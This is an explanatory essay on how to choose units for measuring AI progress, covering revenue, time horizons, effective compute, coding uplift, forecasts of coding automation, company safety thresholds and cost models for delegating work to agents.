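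Revenue has a true zero and equal units, so using it to measure progress avoids assumptions about tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He points out that OpenAI has grown 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. Combined growth therefore speeds up as Anthropic's share of the total increases, even if neither company's growth does. For example, if a company with $10 billion in revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and one with $1 billion grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

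### Whether small models catch up

The choice of unit can reverse a forecast. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that models trained on a small fixed budget will eventually perform about as well as the most expensive ones, because both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods, and extra compute brings diminishing returns.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that this depends on the measure. Its authors, who include all three from the earlier paper, call a measure "meek" if the gap between small and large models eventually shrinks to nothing, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, as long as more compute never lowers the score, because small and large models both approach the limit and the large ones just get there sooner.

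A measure without a limit is meek if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and mighty if it grows as fast or faster, provided its growth is reasonably regular. If the effective compute of a small model grows to *a*^*t* after *t* years and that of a large one to *b*^*t*, the logarithms are *t* · log *a* and *t* · log *b*, which keep moving apart. Their ratio is constant, so taking the logarithm again gives a constant gap. Time horizons are mighty because they grow as a power of compute. An index like the ECI, which rises with the logarithm of compute, is also mighty.

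In this invented example, a small model's effective compute grows tenfold a year and a large model's grows a hundredfold. Both start with an error rate of 50% on some test, and that rate falls to a tenth of its previous value each time effective compute grows by a factor of 10^10.

| Year | Errors, small model | Errors, large model | Gap in score | Gap in nines of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
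| 5 | 15.8% | 5% | 10.8 points | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 points | 1 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.5 points | 2 |

The small model is catching up if the gap is measured in percentage points, but falling behind if it is measured in nines. Which measure matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues describe one engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time, and another who wants to hand over the longest possible task. The first will eventually see little difference between cheap and expensive models, while the second will keep benefiting from the expensive ones.

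The same applies to risk. Small and large models might misbehave equally rarely in a test, but their expected harm could still diverge if more capable models do more damage each time. Fogelson and colleagues argue that if a dangerous capability has a natural limit, many developers will eventually have it, and regulators will have to reach all of them. If it has no limit, they expect the strongest versions to stay with a few wealthy companies.

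In the example, the number of years by which the small model lags the large one doesn't depend on the unit of capability. In year 10 the small model reaches the level that the large one reached in year 5, and in year 20 it reaches the large one's year-10 level. Its lag has grown from five years to ten, even though the gap in test scores has almost disappeared.

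## Choosing the unit for the purpose

People use AI measurements for different decisions. A forecaster needs a number that stays meaningful over years of growth, and a company's safety team needs one that gives warning before a model becomes dangerous. A manager wants to know what finished work will cost. A government needs an overview of many abilities, written so that people outside the field can understand it.

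### Forecasting when AI will automate coding

To predict when an event will happen, a forecaster needs a measure with a long, regular history and needs to know what value it will have at the time of the event. Time horizons have such a history, but nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace programmers.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses two units to do this:

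1. The forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend and guess what horizon an automated coder would have.
2. They convert that horizon into the effective compute needed to reach it.
3. They simulate how fast a leading company's effective compute will grow, given its chips, its staff and the help it gets from its own AI.

Effective compute ties a forecast to the causes of AI progress, so the forecast can account for a chip shortage or for AI that speeds up research. Extending a straight line on METR's time-horizon chart can't account for either.

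The result depends heavily on what METR's Thomas Kwa calls the doubling difficulty growth factor, which determines whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less effective compute than the one before. As a simplified example in calendar time, suppose the horizon is now 5 hours and the next doubling takes five months. Twelve doublings would lengthen the horizon to about ten working years.

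| Each doubling takes | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 13.6 months | 3 years |
| The same time | 15 months | 5 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 16.6 months | 8.9 years |

After three doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are only three months apart. Choosing a different curve can change a measured horizon by a factor of 1.5, which is also about three months of growth at this pace, so more than a year of data would not distinguish the cases. By the twelfth doubling, however, they are six years apart. One poorly measured number can therefore move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

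The AI Futures Project expects each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. In the table's first row, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, calculated that assuming steady exponential growth would push his forecast for an automated coder back five years, to 2034. If horizons kept doubling every four months, the forecast would move only to 2030.

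The argument about infinity may be more about the unit than about AI. Once a model can complete tasks of any length, its horizon could rise sharply even if the underlying abilities are improving steadily. Forecasters would then have reason to change how they convert horizons into abilities, but not to expect faster research.

The end point is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough, or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter one, or about ten more doublings. Those doublings add three and a half years to the forecast if horizons double every four months, and six years if they double every seven.

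The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved by years, and new measurements were not always the main reason. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its April 2025 model had, mainly because the forecasters changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research. Three months later, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

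In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. Naam objects that the scenario overestimates by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that AI can do. That comparison is partly unfair, because the scenario's horizons are on METR's scale and its writers knew that real work might be harder.

The same update gives most weight to a different unit, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about spring 2028.

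Uplift has a much clearer end point. If an automated coder required an uplift of 32 instead of 20, it would arrive less than four months later. The starting point is less certain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and reaching the end point from there would take 45 months instead of 21. METR thinks the study's results were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

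The evidence on growth is also poor. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from another survey. The project also tried revenue as a unit, and all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three and acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

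Uplift is still the better unit for this purpose, provided someone measures it in repeated experiments. Infobae reports that METR heard at Anthropic that the company's research was advancing mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work. A time horizon measures what an agent finishes alone, so it can miss much of the effect forecasters care about.

Kwa avoids time horizons altogether in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). His model has eight adjustable numbers, against 33 in the AI Futures Model. The share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can automate rises with effective compute *E*:

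*f* = *σ*(*v* · ln(*E*/*E*½))

Here *E*½ is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and *v* is how quickly more compute turns into more automation. Kwa puts 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2. If 1/*v* is 3, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 20 times as much effective compute, and going from 50% to 99% takes about a million times as much.

Kwa assumes that compute initially grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At that constant rate, going from 50% to 99% automation would take 5.4 years if 1/*v* is 3, 2.7 years if it is 1.5, and 7.5 years if it is 4.2. The full model also includes slower compute growth later and AI's help with research. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

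This avoids having to decide which horizon is long enough, but *v* is just as hard to measure. Kwa calls his inputs educated guesses and thinks the model can't be tested on the years before 2026, because there was little automation to observe. He suggests estimating *v* from repeated uplift studies, or by giving older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones.

### Setting safety thresholds inside a company

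AI companies need different units for deciding when to test a model for dangerous abilities and for deciding what to do if it has them.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, used effective compute to schedule model tests. It required new tests after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

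A fourfold step is reasonable because, with the exponent that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, it lengthens the time horizon by a factor of 1.9, so the company would test about once each time the horizon doubles. The calendar rule covers improvements that the compute rule misses, since a small amount of reasoning training can improve a model a great deal. Errors in the efficiency multiplier are also tolerable, because a somewhat high estimate only leads to an unnecessary test.

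Effective compute can't show what a model might be used for, so the companies define their actual thresholds as abilities. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model with existing safeguards if the model was far enough from having those abilities. It had to strengthen the safeguards before deploying a model that had passed a threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective from July) describes four thresholds in words. Two concern chemical or biological weapons, one for AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them, and one for AI that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The other two concern AI with enough access and autonomy to carry out damaging sabotage, and AI that automates research in sensitive fields.

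Descriptions like these refer directly to the harm, but people can interpret them differently. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that companies may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment.

The research threshold is the most quantitative. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if progress doubles and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year. On an index that rises with the logarithm of effective compute, 81-fold growth adds twice as many points as ninefold growth, so Anthropic can look for the doubling in the slope of its AECI.

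Anthropic compares the new pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. Only the second comparison, which is with earlier models, depends on the scale used to measure capability.

The evidence is now close to the threshold. Mowshowitz gives a speedup of at least 1.5, from the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later, METR estimated a speedup of 1.9, with an interval that includes 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the report and the policy to mean that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

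According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. That makes AI's share uncertain, but the policy requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible. If the threshold is meant as a warning, it would be sensible to act once 2 is well inside the interval, because waiting until the whole interval is above 2 could take much longer and the risk would grow in the meantime.

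Staff surveys are a poor substitute for such measurements. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the size, wording and framing of a staff survey on model use, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use specific abilities. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. This probably explains why OpenAI surveyed researchers, asking them to choose between its newest model and such an engineer. A model can reach the "Critical" level by making an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 in a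 fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one level for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 pace, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. OpenAI's comparison with o1 and o3 is the easiest of these to interpret because it measures time between two known models, though someone still has to judge which later improvement is equally large.

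### Delegating or buying work

A 50% horizon isn't enough for a manager to decide which tasks to hand over, partly because it leaves out the human work that delegation still requires. Kwa explained in his January note for METR that estimating a speedup requires knowing how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the rest themselves.

The simplest plan is to let the agent try once, check the result, and have an employee do the job if the agent failed. The expected cost is

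agent's cost + cost of checking + (1 − *p*) × cost of doing it by hand,

where *p* is the agent's success rate. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, has cost measures built on the same parts. As METR describes them, they combine a model's win rate with the cost of running it, expert review and human rework.

Suppose a task takes an employee three hours at $100 an hour and an agent's attempt costs $10. The table compares the cost of delegating the task to the agent under different conditions with the $300 cost of giving it directly to the employee.

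| Success rate | Cost of checking | Failures the check misses | Damage per missed failure | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 | None | – | $210 |
| 50% | $200 | None | – | $360 |
| 50% | $50 | 1 in 10 | $2,000 | $295 |
| 50% | $50 | 1 in 10 | $5,000 | $445 |
| 98% | $50 | 1 in 10 | $5,000 | $75 |

In the first four rows, the agent has the same 50% horizon of three hours, but delegation saves $90 in the best case and loses $145 in the worst. To save money, the agent has to succeed more than 20% of the time if checking takes half an hour and catches every failure, and more than 70% of the time if checking takes two hours. The last two rows show how much a very high success rate matters when missed failures are expensive.

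With the slope typical of METR's tasks, doubling the agent's horizon raises its success rate on this task from 50% to 65%. In the first row, that reduces the cost by only about a fifth, from $210 to $166, because the employee still has to check every result. Kwa also expects a better agent's remaining failures to be more complicated, so each may take a person longer to fix.

Agents are also better at work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that 50% horizons on such software tasks are about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, and describes a factor well above 100 as plausible. The author had expected a factor of about four. A manager should therefore sort tasks by how easily someone can check them before sorting them by length.

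OpenAI's researchers delegate a lot to agents, even though the agents fail at more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. By mid-August the research staff used the equivalent of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. OpenAI found that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff to keep their coding agents for three months.

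However, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of tokens a day in October at list prices. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for skilled work on NanoGPT, that would buy 16 hours of human labour. A manager paying list prices would have to take the agent's cost into account, whereas the $10 in the example is nearly negligible.

Someone buying finished work can also look at tests that grade it directly. One such test, GDPval, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

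The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

These scores are from 2025, so they are a better guide to how the tests differ than to what current agents can do. The projects in the Remote Labor Index took people about 29 hours on average, while GDPval tasks took about seven. Many of the projects also require 3D models, animation or other files that are hard for an agent to inspect, whereas GDPval tasks come with the necessary background and mostly involve producing documents. A company will learn more from GDPval if it buys slide decks and more from the Remote Labor Index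 if it buys animations.

Neither score measures the share of jobs that AI can take over. A model that matches or beats the expert in 71% of comparisons does worse in the other 29%, and the buyer has to pay someone to find out which ones. The score can serve as a first estimate of *p* for similar work, but the buyer needs a trial to find out how much it costs to check the model's work and redo what fails.

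### Informing the public and governments

METR's time-horizon chart has become the best-known picture of AI progress. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the boom is slowing or accelerating, while AI companies compete for the longest horizon. The article suggests that saying the chart is holding up the world's stock markets may be only a slight exaggeration.

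A single curve of time horizons shows the pace of progress well, and readers understand hours. But a government planning for hospitals, schools and factories needs to know about abilities that a suite of software tasks barely tests.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a different kind of measure in June 2025. Its AI Capability Indicators have nine scales with five levels each. A description in words defines each level, and level 5 means that AI matches all the human abilities on that scale. Experts gave these first ratings to AI as it stood in late 2024:

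| Level | Abilities |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision |
| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence |

An education ministry can compare the descriptions with what it wants pupils to learn, and a labour ministry can compare them with what jobs require. The profile also shows that AI may be much closer to human performance in one ability than in another, which a single curve would not reveal.

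The levels are ordinal, so the average of these nine ratings, 2.4, has no clear meaning. Five levels are also too few to show whether progress has sped up, since a model can improve for years without reaching the next one.

Expert ratings also go out of date quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry, which a problem-solving rating from 2024 can't reflect. Governments need a rating date next to every level, and they need the ratings updated at least as often as they make plans that depend on them.

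The two kinds of measure work best together. A public report could use levels to describe what AI can do in each area and a time horizon to show how fast it is improving at software. The time-horizon chart could include error bars and name the kind of task in its title. To compare countries or companies, the report could give how many months one is behind another, which readers can understand without learning a new scale.

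### Units by purpose

The table adds some narrower decisions to these four. Where possible, the second unit relies on different evidence from the first, so that the same error is less likely to affect both.

| Purpose | Best choice | Check it with | Commonest misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the automation of coding | Coding uplift from repeated experiments | Time horizon, with effective compute as the input | Extending a trend to an end point that nobody can justify |
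| Deciding when to test a model for dangers | Growth in effective compute since the last tests | A fixed calendar interval | Skipping tests because compute has barely grown |
| Deciding which safeguards a model needs | A specific ability, tested directly | Trend in a capability index | Treating a modest overall score as proof that a model is safe |
| Choosing which models a law covers | Training compute | Tests of specific abilities | Ranking models by compute |
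| Delegating or buying work | Cost per accepted result, including checking and redoing | GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, for similar work | Handing over every task shorter than the 50% horizon |
| Dividing a research budget between people and agents | Expenditure horizon | Cost of a fixed improvement | Quoting a horizon without the assumed cost of human work |
| Comparing architectures | Prediction loss at equal compute, for several sizes | Serial depth, if hidden reasoning matters | Crediting the design for better training data |
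| Informing the public and governments | Levels described in words for each ability | Time horizon, with its error bars and kind of task | Presenting a curve for software as progress in all of AI |
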